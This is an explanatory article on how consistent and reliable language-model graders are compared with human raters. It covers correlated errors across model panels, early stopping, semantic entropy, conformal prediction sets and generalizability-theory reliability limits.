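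The advantage of reconsidering is less certain than these figures suggest. Critics reanalysed the data and found that about 20% of the plain second estimates were identical to the first, compared with 1% of the reconsidered ones. The two methods produced about the same gain on a measure that did not depend on the number of identical answers. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accept that the advantage depends on the measure, but argue that the comparison should include people's reluctance to change their answers because it is a real part of how they respond. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing*, research by Gaertig and Simmons suggests that making the process more explicit can cancel the benefit of a second guess.

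Practice can also remove the benefit. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people estimated how many asterisks they had just seen. Untrained people improved their accuracy by averaging their own answers. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people were much more accurate, but their own answers varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, although averaging across people still did. The Qwen3 graders also repeated their verdicts too closely for extra passes to correct much, but they lacked the trained people's accuracy.

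Having a model grader compare two answers again with their order swapped is much like asking a person to reconsider a judgement. If the grader favours whichever answer comes first, the bias helps a different answer in each pass, so averaging the passes helps offset it. Averaging two guesses helps in a similar way when one is too high and the other too low. Wang and colleagues averaged the results from both orders for this reason.

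### Extra passes or different models?

If another person's estimate helps more than one's own second estimate, a panel of different models should help more than repeated passes of one. How much more depends on how many errors the models share. When k votes have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes that would contain as much information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

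With independent errors, five votes are worth five. With a correlation of 1, they are worth one. The table applies the formula to five votes in each case, using the correlations that researchers measured:

| Source of the votes | Error correlation | What five votes would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes of one Qwen3 model | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Repeated passes of one MiniMax model | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
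| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 2.7 |

The figures come from different sets of cases, so the exact order of the rows is uncertain. But even the panels lose at least about half the value of their votes to shared errors.

The nine-model figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Each model judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared its verdict with the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. On the first of three datasets, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. At the same average correlation, an unlimited number of models would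 be worth no more than 2.6 independent votes.

The panel's accuracy on that dataset was 72.0%, almost the same as its best member, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison slightly favors the single model, because Kohli identified the best one from its results on the same items, and a team would have to pick one in advance. The nine models averaged 67.5% on the first dataset, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly chosen model would be on average.

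Kohli's equivalent figures for human annotators are 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, so people shared fewer errors than the models did. But the correct label in this study is whichever one most annotators chose, so a mistake that most of them share counts as correct. People's errors may therefore look more independent than they are.

Choosing more accurate models doesn't stop them from making the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of RewardBench pairs, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, about one percentage point above their average. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the vote was right 68% of the time, below the three models' average of 71%.

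Adding weaker models to a panel makes its errors more varied but also more frequent. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open-weight ones, which raised the number of effective votes on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8. The combined panel was the most accurate on the safety dataset, at 71.3%, but on RewardBench it scored 91.5%, below the three frontier models' 93.3%. They say in their introduction that mixing gave the highest accuracy, but this holds for only one of the two datasets. As they point out, the number of effective votes measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority will be.

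Researchers disagree about whether it helps to choose models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.42 for frontier models from different providers and 0.40 for three Gemini models, so changing the provider made no visible difference, but the experiment included only six frontier models. *Correlated Errors* also used a different measure, which was how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

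Even a grader of a different type may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by Jev, the model that returns probabilities. A second model of Jev's type, from another company, also shared errors with the language models. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including overly literal reading and a reluctance to award the top level, but its data can't show which are responsible. If the written standard leaves out a convention that the human raters all know, for instance, every grader may make the same mistake, and adding the convention to the standard would help more than adding votes.

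### Stopping early on clear cases

With a fixed number of passes, the grader judges an obvious slur as many times as the holiday-home comment. A team that plans a vote of eleven can avoid some of these passes without changing any result by stopping as soon as one verdict has six votes. This takes about six passes if the grader gives the same verdict 99% of the time, and about nine if its two verdicts are equally likely.

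Stopping sooner takes fewer verdicts but adds some risk of settling on the less common one. Suppose the team stops whenever the first three verdicts match. For a case with p = 0.99, this happens 97% of the time and almost always gives the modal verdict. With p = 0.6, the first three verdicts match 28% of the time, and nearly a quarter of those matches give the less common verdict.

*BARS* adds the option of giving no answer. Its method tracks the gap between the two most common answers as the passes come in. If the gap is clearly wide, it stops after a short run of identical answers. Otherwise, it estimates whether the remaining passes could settle the answer. If so, it runs them and takes the majority. If not, it declines to answer. Liu and colleagues tested the method on answers to maths problems, not on graders' verdicts. On simple word problems, it used 22.3% fewer passes than a fixed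 eight per question but declined to answer 18.8% of the questions. A grading team could send the declined cases to a person or another model.

The paper proves limits on the errors of a cautious version of the method, but its experiments with language models used a more practical version without those guarantees. Both versions aim only to find the model's most common answer, so they can also stop early when the model is consistently wrong.

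Other methods reduce the number of passes across a whole evaluation. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps testing items with uncertain results and stops once the estimates are precise or stable enough. In an example with 200 items and ten planned passes each, it removed 57% to 97% of the trials across nine settings and reached equivalent overall conclusions.

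*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested whether concentrating passes on the uncertain answers reduces the number needed. Two graders scored 100 answers from 1 to 5, and the goal was to count the answers that a grader would give a 5 on more than 75% of passes. The paper simulated the passes from the graders' word probabilities, so the true count was known. Concentrating passes on the uncertain answers achieved the same accuracy as spreading them evenly, with 81% to 88% fewer passes. With a less suitable statistical model, the same strategy produced overconfident estimates, and ranges meant to contain the true count 90% of the time did so in only 13% to 23% of runs.

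## What does a changed verdict reveal about uncertainty?

If a grader judges two comments ten times each and splits 6 to 4 on the first and 10 to 0 on the second, the first was probably harder for that grader to decide. How much the split reveals about the comment itself depends on why the verdict changed.

### The margin account

The simplest explanation is that a rater forms an impression of how strongly the case points towards a verdict and compares that impression with a cut-off. On every pass, something shifts the impression slightly, such as a lapse of attention in a person or a differently worded opening in a model's reasoning. The verdict changes only if the shift is larger than the case's margin and goes towards the cut-off. If the shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the margin is m, then:

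minority share = Φ(−m / σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x.

| Margin, in standard deviations of the shifts | Minority share | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% |

How often a verdict changes depends only on the ratio of m to σ, so frequent changes can come from a close case (small m) or an erratic rater (large σ). Repeating one case can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing it with the rater's other cases can. If the rater is steady on most of them, σ is probably small and this case is close.

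Jev returns a probability for each rubric item, and that probability's distance from 0.5 serves as the margin, which allows a direct test of the account. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev's verdict changed only on items whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5, as the account predicts. This held for all three ways of putting the question to Jev.

Small movements can reverse only close verdicts, so part of the result is arithmetic. The experiment adds evidence that the movements were small. If one pass had dropped an item from 0.8 to 0.4, its average would have been 0.72, well outside the band, and no item showed that pattern.

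The Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, returned identical probabilities in two runs a few minutes apart. Some of its items may have been near-ties, but with no noise to shift the probabilities, their verdicts could not change. Unchanged verdicts are therefore weak evidence that the cases were clear, particularly at temperature zero, where the verdicts that change are mostly near-ties.

The psychologist Asher Koriat's self-consistency model connects the margin to confidence and speed in people. In this model, a person choosing between two answers draws a small sample of considerations from memory and picks the answer most of them favour. The more these considerations agree, the more confident the person feels. On another day, a different sample may favour the other answer.

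If the moderator draws seven considerations about the holiday-home comment, and each has a 60% chance of favouring "hateful", she will choose "hateful" 71% of the time, with 69% of her considerations supporting it on average. When she chooses "acceptable", only 63% will support it on average. If each consideration had an 80% chance of favouring "hateful", she would choose it 97% of the time, with average support of 81%.

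The model therefore predicts that people are more confident about cases they judge consistently and, on any one case, more confident when they give their usual verdict. Koriat found both patterns when he asked people the same questions several times, and people also gave their more frequent answers faster. In the kidney experiments, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice, as the model predicts. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that people's judgements also become less consistent as the number of cues increases.

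In Koriat's model, a person's confidence depends on whether the considerations that come to mind agree, not on whether they are true. If most of them support the wrong answer, the person will give that answer quickly and consistently.

### Three reasons for a narrow margin

Three different problems could each lead a grader to call the holiday-home comment hateful on 60% of passes. The grader may lack knowledge or skill. For example, it may not know that local people often use "these people" to refer to immigrants without naming them. It may be missing information, such as the comment this one replied to, which would have made the target clear. Or the rule may not decide the case, because it doesn't say whether a hostile remark with two possible targets counts as hateful.

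Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, makes a related distinction between human annotators' errors, such as slips of attention, and plausible variation, which can arise because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, people really disagree or several answers are correct. Plank also notes that researchers have largely overlooked the problem of telling the two apart.

Changing one thing at a time can help to identify the source:

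| Source of the doubt | After supplying missing facts | After clarifying the rule | Skilled raters on the same case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader lacks knowledge or skill | Usually little change | Little change, or worse if the rule becomes harder to follow | Mostly agree |
| The facts are incomplete | The verdict settles | Little change | Waver, or assume different facts |
| The rule does not decide the case | Little change | The verdict settles | Differ, though each may be consistent |

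To test whether facts are missing, the moderator's team could show the grader the earlier comment and run another ten passes. If the verdict becomes consistent, in either direction, the missing context was probably the cause. Any addition to the input might change the verdict in a close case, so the team should also try adding an irrelevant comment of similar length. It should keep the facts in the same order because *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that paraphrasing the material left its uncertainty estimates stable, but reordering the evidence changed them materially.

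The best evidence on how clarifying a rule affects agreement comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 studies and had 13 language models label them under the same written instructions. Each task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat. For one task with poor agreement, they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

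The three coders were the researchers, so they may have shared an understanding that went beyond the new instructions, and they had labelled the same texts before. The models had only the instructions, but most of the recent ones also came to agree more with the coders, and several reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions, as one would expect if they lacked skill. The experiment measured agreement between raters, so it doesn't show whether each rater also became more consistent on repeated passes.

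Rewording the question reveals less about the source of uncertainty, but it can show whether a steady verdict depends on the exact phrasing. Nakamura and colleagues made 64 versions of their instructions by including or omitting each of six components, and tested them all on seven open-weight models. In the studies with better human agreement, GPT-OSS-20B gave different labels under two randomly chosen versions about 4% of the time when the three coders agreed on the text and 17% when they did not. Six of the seven models were significantly more sensitive to the instructions on texts that divided the coders. However, some versions left out the classification rules entirely, so the test changed the content of the instructions as well as their wording.

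A model's verdict can also respond to wording in ways that people's verdicts don't. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compared how much the share of tweets labelled offensive or hateful varied between designs of the same task. For offensive language, the standard deviation was 3.3 percentage points for people and 4.6 for models. For hate speech, it was 2.7 for people and 5.1 for models. The sizes are hard to compare because the people and the models saw different sets of designs. But asking about offence and hate together also had opposite effects on the two groups, lowering the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6 percentage points and raising the models' share by 2.7.

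Comparing the grader with skilled people is often the quickest way to check its knowledge. If they agree easily on a case where its verdict changes, it probably lacks knowledge they have. If their verdicts change too, the team should look at the facts and the rule before replacing the grader.

### Semantic entropy

Repeated passes can also give a numerical estimate of a model's uncertainty. The best-known method, semantic entropy, comes from research on detecting made-up answers. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it in 2024 and found it a reliable signal of factual errors.

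The researcher asks the model the same question several times at a temperature above zero, then groups the answers by meaning. A second model usually does the grouping by checking whether each answer follows from the other. "Paris" and "It is in Paris" belong together, while "Lyon" starts a new group. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

The result is 0 bits if all the answers mean the same thing. With five samples, the maximum is 2.32 bits, when all five differ in meaning.

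*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that was sampled five times on a multiple-choice question and answered D, A, B, D and C. The answer shares were 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.92 bits. This was above the system's threshold of 1.34, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

The paper contrasts this with the small model's word-by-word probabilities, which had shown no uncertainty about D. But if a model gives the letter D a probability above 0.999, five ordinary samples will almost always all be D, so the variation probably came from a higher temperature or some other difference between the runs.

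Grouping by meaning is important because different wordings often mean the same thing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* found a correlation of about zero between the raw entropy of the words and the uncertainty it aimed to measure.

For a grader with only two possible verdicts, the groups are the labels, so semantic entropy contains the same information as the minority share. A minority share of 14% corresponds to 0.58 bits and one of 40% to 0.97 bits. Semantic entropy could be more useful for a grader's explanations. If all ten verdicts on the holiday-home comment are "hateful", but the grader names immigrants as the target in five explanations and second-home owners in the other five, the entropy is 0 bits for the verdicts and 1 bit for the explanations.

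Like the minority share, entropy comes out too low when there are few passes. If a grader gives its modal verdict 90% of the time, the estimate from five passes will be zero 59% of the time.

### Does agreement between samples predict correctness?

Researchers often test an uncertainty measure by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

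*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. With five samples per question, the average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but the two groups overlapped so much that the AUC was only 0.58. In the same paper, methods that read the model's internal activity reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.92.

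TruthfulQA is an especially hard test for this method. A model that has learned a popular myth will probably repeat it on every pass. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a consistently wrong model has a semantic entropy of zero. The method should do better where the model is guessing, because guesses vary between passes.

A grader's margin has a similar, moderate relationship with its accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared graders with human ratings on seven collections. On six of them, the AUC was 0.57 to 0.70 for Jev's confidence and 0.60 to 0.78 for the Decider's. On the seventh, a set of essays by English learners, both were close to 0.5. These figures use the confidence from a single pass, not repeated samples.

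Jev's main error was scoring the essays about one level too low on a five-level scale. The paper rounds half-levels up when it averages the human scores, but that explains only about a quarter of the gap. The paper suggests that the cause is an unwritten convention among the human raters. If so, there is no reason to expect a grader that wasn't given the convention to change its verdict between runs when it breaks the convention.

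### Prediction sets

A team that has some human scores can use conformal prediction to estimate how far to trust a grader on each case. The team runs the grader on cases that people have already scored and finds how wide a range it needs to include the human score in, say, 90% of those cases. For a new case, the method then returns a set of plausible scores, such as 3 and 4, instead of a single score. If the new cases resemble the old ones, the sets will contain the human score at least 90% of the time on average, though not necessarily for every type of case.

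The width of the set can vary between cases if the method accounts for the grader's uncertainty. A grader that puts nearly all its probability on a 4 may get a set with one score, while one that divides its probability between 2, 3 and 4 may get a set with all three.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar applied prediction sets to four graders that scored news summaries from 1 to 5. They report that set width indicated reliability on individual cases, with a rank correlation of 0.576 over 1,918 judgements. The average set contained about three of the five scores for relevance but about 4.9 for fluency and factual consistency, so the method could rule out almost no scores on those two criteria.

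The widths for different graders had an average correlation of 0.32 to 0.38, which means that two graders share only about 10% to 14% of the variation in width. Some documents do seem harder for all the graders, but most of the variation comes from something else. The correlation is therefore too weak to prove, as Gupta and Kumar claim, that width measures how difficult a document is and not noise in a particular grader.

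They also looked for circular preferences, such as preferring summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. On average, only 0.8% to 4.1% of possible circles occurred, but between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one, so a low average rate can hide inconsistent judgments on many documents.

Prediction sets can detect steady errors that repeated passes miss. If a grader always scores two points above the human raters, ten passes will agree perfectly, but comparing its scores with the human scores will show the problem and widen the sets. The method requires enough human scores from similar cases, and those scores have to be worth matching.

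### Do models waver where people disagree?

If models change their verdicts on the cases people disagree about, a team could cheaply find cases for human review by running a model repeatedly. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by running each of seven open-weight models ten times at temperature 1 on all 1,400 texts. They counted a text as unstable if its label changed at least once.

| Model | Unstable when the three coders agreed | Unstable when the coders disagreed | Clear difference? |
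|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.2% | 40.6% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.0% | 6.0% | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% | No |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.9% | No |

The four negative results differ in strength. The Gemma models and Qwen2.5-7B changed their labels on so few texts that a real link between label changes and coder disagreement would be hard to detect. Gemma 3 27B was about twice as likely to change its label on texts that divided the coders, but it did so on only roughly eight texts in one group and nine in the other. Mistral's result is stronger evidence against a general link because its labels changed often, and on both kinds of text.

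Even GPT-OSS-20B, which had the strongest link, would be only a rough guide for human review. The coders disagreed on 395 of the 1,400 texts, or 28%. The rates in the table imply that they disagreed on about 59% of the texts where GPT-OSS changed its verdict, roughly twice the average. But flagging those texts would have missed about six in ten of the contested ones. About 70% of the texts flagged by Qwen2.5-14B would have been contested, but the flags would have caught only 6% of all contested texts.

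Three coders also give only a rough measure of human disagreement. If people were evenly divided on a text, three of them would still give it the same label a quarter of the time. Some contested texts therefore ended up in the "agreed" group, which would make any real link look weaker.

Disagreement between models was a more dependable sign of disagreement among human coders than changes in a single model's labels. In the studies with higher human agreement, two models drawn at random from the 13 gave different labels to about 7.5% of the texts the coders agreed on and 25% of the texts they disagreed on. In the other studies, the figures were 8.5% and 24%. A team that uses several models doesn't have to know in advance which model's label changes are informative.

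A model can also give an estimate of its uncertainty in a single pass. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to assign a probability to each possible label for news sentences and social media comments. On the news sentences, human agreement rose as Luna's and Sonnet's probabilities became more concentrated on one label, while the pattern for Qwen was weaker and uneven. In the hate speech task, people agreed most about the comments each model was most certain about, but agreement showed no steady trend at lower levels of certainty.

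Research on other tasks is also divided. Falk and Lapesa found in 2025 that a text's complexity drove both human and model uncertainty about its moral content, but they used models trained specifically for the task. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), which describes their work, concludes that general-purpose models can label emotions but don't capture the uncertainty about those labels.

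These comparisons concern disagreement between people, which can occur even when each person would repeat their own label. Researchers would have to retest both people and models to find out whether they change their verdicts on the same cases.

### Graders that are steady and wrong

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with nine human annotators. GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards, wrote 300 answers to questions about facts, maths, reasoning, writing and following instructions. The two small models scored each answer three times from 0 to 100, using a written standard.

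| Grader | All three scores identical | Correlation with average human score | Average distance from human score | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points | 23.0 points too high |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points | 9.5 points too high |

Llama was the more consistent grader but was less accurate. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.59 on factual questions but only 0.03 on maths, where they barely distinguished good answers from bad.

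The average correlation between human annotators was 0.967, which is surprisingly high for ratings of writing and reasoning on a 100-point scale. The paper gives few details about who the annotators were or how they worked. If they shared an unwritten approach to scoring, the models' correlations may be low partly because the models were never given it. Tiwari also doesn't report the model graders' temperature, and a low setting could explain much of their consistency.

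A similar gap appears in *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), which had a model mark passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the passages marked in two runs averaged 0.82 for the Hausa stories. The overlap with the passages people marked was 0.08 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.20 with partial credit. The human annotators agreed with each other much less than the model's runs did, so not all of the mismatch can count as model error.

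Comparing a steady grader with other models may not reveal its errors either. Other language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors, about twice as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. On the collections with several human raters, 62 of the 72 confident errors were on items that had divided the raters. Such splits are probably common when up to five people rate each item, but a model can still give a verdict with high confidence on items where people disagree.

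Training can produce this kind of certainty. Suppose that 60% of raters would call a comment hateful, and a developer rewards a model whenever its label matches that of a randomly chosen rater. If the model answers "hateful" with probability q, its expected reward is:

0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 × q

The reward is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the model towards always answering "hateful", although four in ten raters would disagree. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour, which preserves some variation. With a standard penalty of weight β, the reward minus the penalty is highest when the odds of answering "hateful" are the original odds multiplied by e^(0.2/β). If the model started at even odds and β is 0.05, this means answering "hateful" 98% of the time.

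The developer could preserve the model's uncertainty by instead rewarding it according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's label. The expected reward is then highest when q is 0.6, the actual share of raters who would say "hateful".

The small models in *Do small language models know what they don't know?* often gave every word of a wrong answer a probability above 0.999. Their size may explain this as much as their training does, but a grader this certain would give the same verdict on almost any retest, even when that verdict was wrong. A team could detect the problem by including some cases that many people have labeled and checking whether the grader is as certain about cases that split those people 60–40 as it is about cases on which nearly all of them agreed.

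## How does self-inconsistency limit agreement between raters, and how many repeats does a study need?

Two raters can hold the same view of a case and still give different verdicts. If two moderators each call a comment a violation on 80% of passes, both say "violation" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both say "no violation" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They therefore agree on 68% of paired verdicts, which is also how often each would agree with her own earlier verdict.

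Correcting for chance makes the agreement look worse. Suppose half of a batch consists of comments like this one, while both moderators call each of the remaining comments a violation on 20% of passes. Raw agreement is still 68%, but half of all verdicts are now "violation", so chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.36. A researcher who saw that value might suspect that the moderators read the rule differently, when each is only inconsistent from one pass to the next.

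If the raters' views do differ, their disagreement divides neatly into two parts. Say that one rater calls a case a violation with probability p and the other with probability q, and that the passes are independent:

disagreement between raters = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the average rate at which the two raters disagree with themselves, and (p − q)² is the disagreement due to the settled difference between their views. Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators disagreed with each other on 31.7% of offence labels and with themselves on 25.6%, so settled differences account for about 6 of the 31.7 percentage points. The real share may be higher, because any lasting change of view during the two-week wait also counts as inconsistency.

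A more consistent rater agrees with others more often, even if its views are no better. A grader that always gives the moderators' usual verdict would match each of them 80% of the time (a kappa of 0.60), while the moderators match each other only 68% of the time. When a model agrees with people more often than people agree with each other, the only reason may be that the model is more consistent.

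### The limit for scores

Scores have a similar limit:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of rater A × reliability of rater B)

*A standard for test reliability in group research* credits this formula to the psychologist Charles Spearman. Random errors spread out each rater's scores without making the two sets rise and fall together, so they weaken the correlation. Since a true correlation can't exceed 1, the observed one can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a person's scores have a reliability of 0.60 and a grader's have 0.90, the highest expected correlation is √(0.60 × 0.90), or about 0.73. An observed correlation of 0.66 would then imply a true one of about 0.90.

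The limit holds only if the two raters' errors are independent. If a person sees the grader's score before giving their own, a random error by the grader can shift the person's score in the same direction, and the observed correlation can exceed the limit. A larger sample can compensate for low reliability when testing whether the correlation differs from zero, but it doesn't raise the limit.

Dividing by the square root to recover the true correlation is risky when the reliabilities are uncertain. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?* found a correlation of 0.70 between static and dynamic ratings of physical attractiveness. Correcting it with a retest reliability of 0.73 gives 0.96, while using a reliability of 0.84 from another study gives 0.83. The paper warns against treating either result as a close estimate of the true correlation.

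### Checking a grader against single human labels

Developers often test a model grader by comparing its verdicts with one human label per case. On average, the offence annotators departed from their own usual verdict on a text 15% to 26% of the time. Even a grader that always gave each annotator's usual verdict would therefore match only 74% to 85% of their single labels, so a developer who required 90% agreement would reject every possible grader.

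For scores, the limit on correlation can be very low. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compared a model's estimates of how safe a place looks with people's ratings of images. A single person's rating had a reliability of only 0.138, so no model could be expected to correlate with it above 0.366. The limit rises to 0.780 for the average of ten ratings per image and 0.870 for twenty. The model's correlation was 0.262, against a limit of 0.737 for the number of ratings available, so unreliable ratings explain only part of its weak result.

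The number of raters needed depends on the task. *SCRIBE* (2026) estimates that about 14 raters per item would be needed for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.90 when people judge items out of context, but 25 to 29 when they judge them in context. At that reliability, the limit for a perfect model is 0.95.

A high correlation with the average of many raters also has to be judged against a suitable human benchmark. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used scores from 80 trained raters, whose average was almost free of noise. The mean correlation between one rater and that average was about 0.6, which the paper uses as its main standard for matching a human. But the median rater reached 0.733, so an automated scorer at 0.70 would beat the mean while more than half of the raters still did better.

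The limit on agreement also depends on the level at which researchers average the ratings. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which audits model graders against workers' ratings, estimates the reliability of the human averages at 0.065 for individual tasks, 0.093 for occupations and 0.731 for families of occupations. A perfect grader's agreement with these averages would be limited to about 0.30 for occupations and 0.85 for families. According to the paper, these estimates mix differences between raters with differences between tasks, and can't replace repeated ratings of the same response.

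### Splitting the variance into its sources

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. Suppose several raters each score every case more than once, and the total variance is 1:

| Source | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Some cases deserve higher scores than others | 0.50 |
| Rater | Some raters are harsher than others on every case | 0.05 |
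| Rater-by-case | A rater has a settled view of a particular case that differs from other raters' views | 0.25 |
| Repetition | The same rater gives the same case a different score on another pass | 0.20 |

The case component is the signal, and the others are error. Averaging over raters reduces all three kinds of error, but averaging over one rater's passes reduces only repetition. With r raters and n passes by each:

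reliability = 0.50 / (0.50 + (0.05 + 0.25) / r + 0.20 / (r × n))

For one rater and ten passes, this is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.02), or 0.61. For five raters with one pass each, it is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.06 + 0.04), or 0.83.

| Design | Scores per case | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rater, 1 pass | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 rater, 10 passes | 10 | 0.61 |
| 1 rater, unlimited passes | Unlimited | 0.63 |
| 2 raters, 1 pass each | 2 | 0.67 |
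| 5 raters, 1 pass each | 5 | 0.83 |
| 5 raters, 2 passes each | 10 | 0.86 |
| 10 raters, 1 pass each | 10 | 0.91 |

In this example, two scores from different raters are more reliable than any number of scores from one rater. Researchers call this kind of projection a D-study, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies it to language models that grade essays.

These figures are for absolute scores, so a rater's harshness counts as error. If every rater scores every case and only the order of the cases matters, a rater who is equally harsh on every case does not change that order, and the Stanford AIMS Lab's formula omits the rater component. Reliability for one rater and one pass would then be 0.50 / 0.95, or 0.53.

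An error that all the raters share counts as signal, just as it does when repeated scores are averaged. A panel of five similar models could therefore reach a reliability of 0.83 and still be wrong in the same way on many cases.

### Why one pass per rater isn't enough

With one pass per rater, the rater-by-case and repetition components merge into a single figure of 0.45. A rater who scores an essay unusually low may do so on every reading or only on that one, and a single score can't show which. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) has this limitation because it separates writers, tasks and raters but not repeated scorings, so its last component combines the interaction between all three with leftover noise.

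The difference affects what a researcher should add to a study. Ten passes by one rater leave reliability at 0.50 if all 0.45 comes from raters' settled views, but raise it to 0.84 if all of it comes from raters' inconsistency between passes. Researchers can't tell these cases apart using single-pass data.

A researcher doesn't need many passes to tell these apart. Suppose a grader is perfectly consistent on 72% of cases and tosses a coin on the other 28%, so two passes disagree on 14% of cases on average. With 400 calls, the standard error of that estimate would be 2.5 percentage points for two passes on 200 cases and 3.6 for ten passes on 40 cases. Ten passes do slightly better (2.3 points) if the grader is equally inconsistent on every case, but the graders in several of the studies above were inconsistent mainly on a minority of cases.

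Finding out which particular cases are unstable takes more passes. A grader that gives a case the same verdict ten times could still have a minority share as high as 26%. After fifty identical verdicts, the upper limit is about 6%. (Both limits use 95% confidence.)

A reasonable plan is therefore to use two passes on a random sample of cases to measure overall consistency, and to add passes where individual verdicts matter. To make average scores more reliable, extra money is usually better spent on more raters, because each new rater also adds another pass, unless another rater costs much more than another pass, as when only one person has the necessary expertise.

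When a benchmark is used to compare AI systems, a grader's consistent preference for a particular system's style can also limit reliability, because adding questions doesn't average that preference out. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine model graders score answers from 42 systems three times each on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand estimates that reliability on MT-Bench with one grader would level off at 0.60, however many questions were added. The estimate rises to 0.80 for the six current-generation graders alone; one of the three excluded graders had been included because it was weak. The estimated reliability of one model grader therefore depends on which graders the study includes.

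Changing the question improved reliability more than adding passes could. When graders instead chose between a system's answer and a fixed comparison answer, the limit rose to 0.986, although this test covered only 11 systems. The change also introduced position bias, with systems winning 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers came first.

A team can use several graders without running all of them on every question. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) rotates graders across questions and answers so that each makes the same number of calls. In simulated evaluations with five calls per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full five-grader panel's top model 51% of the time with a single randomly chosen grader and 20% of the time with rotation. Because the panel's average was the standard, the test can't detect biases that all five graders share.

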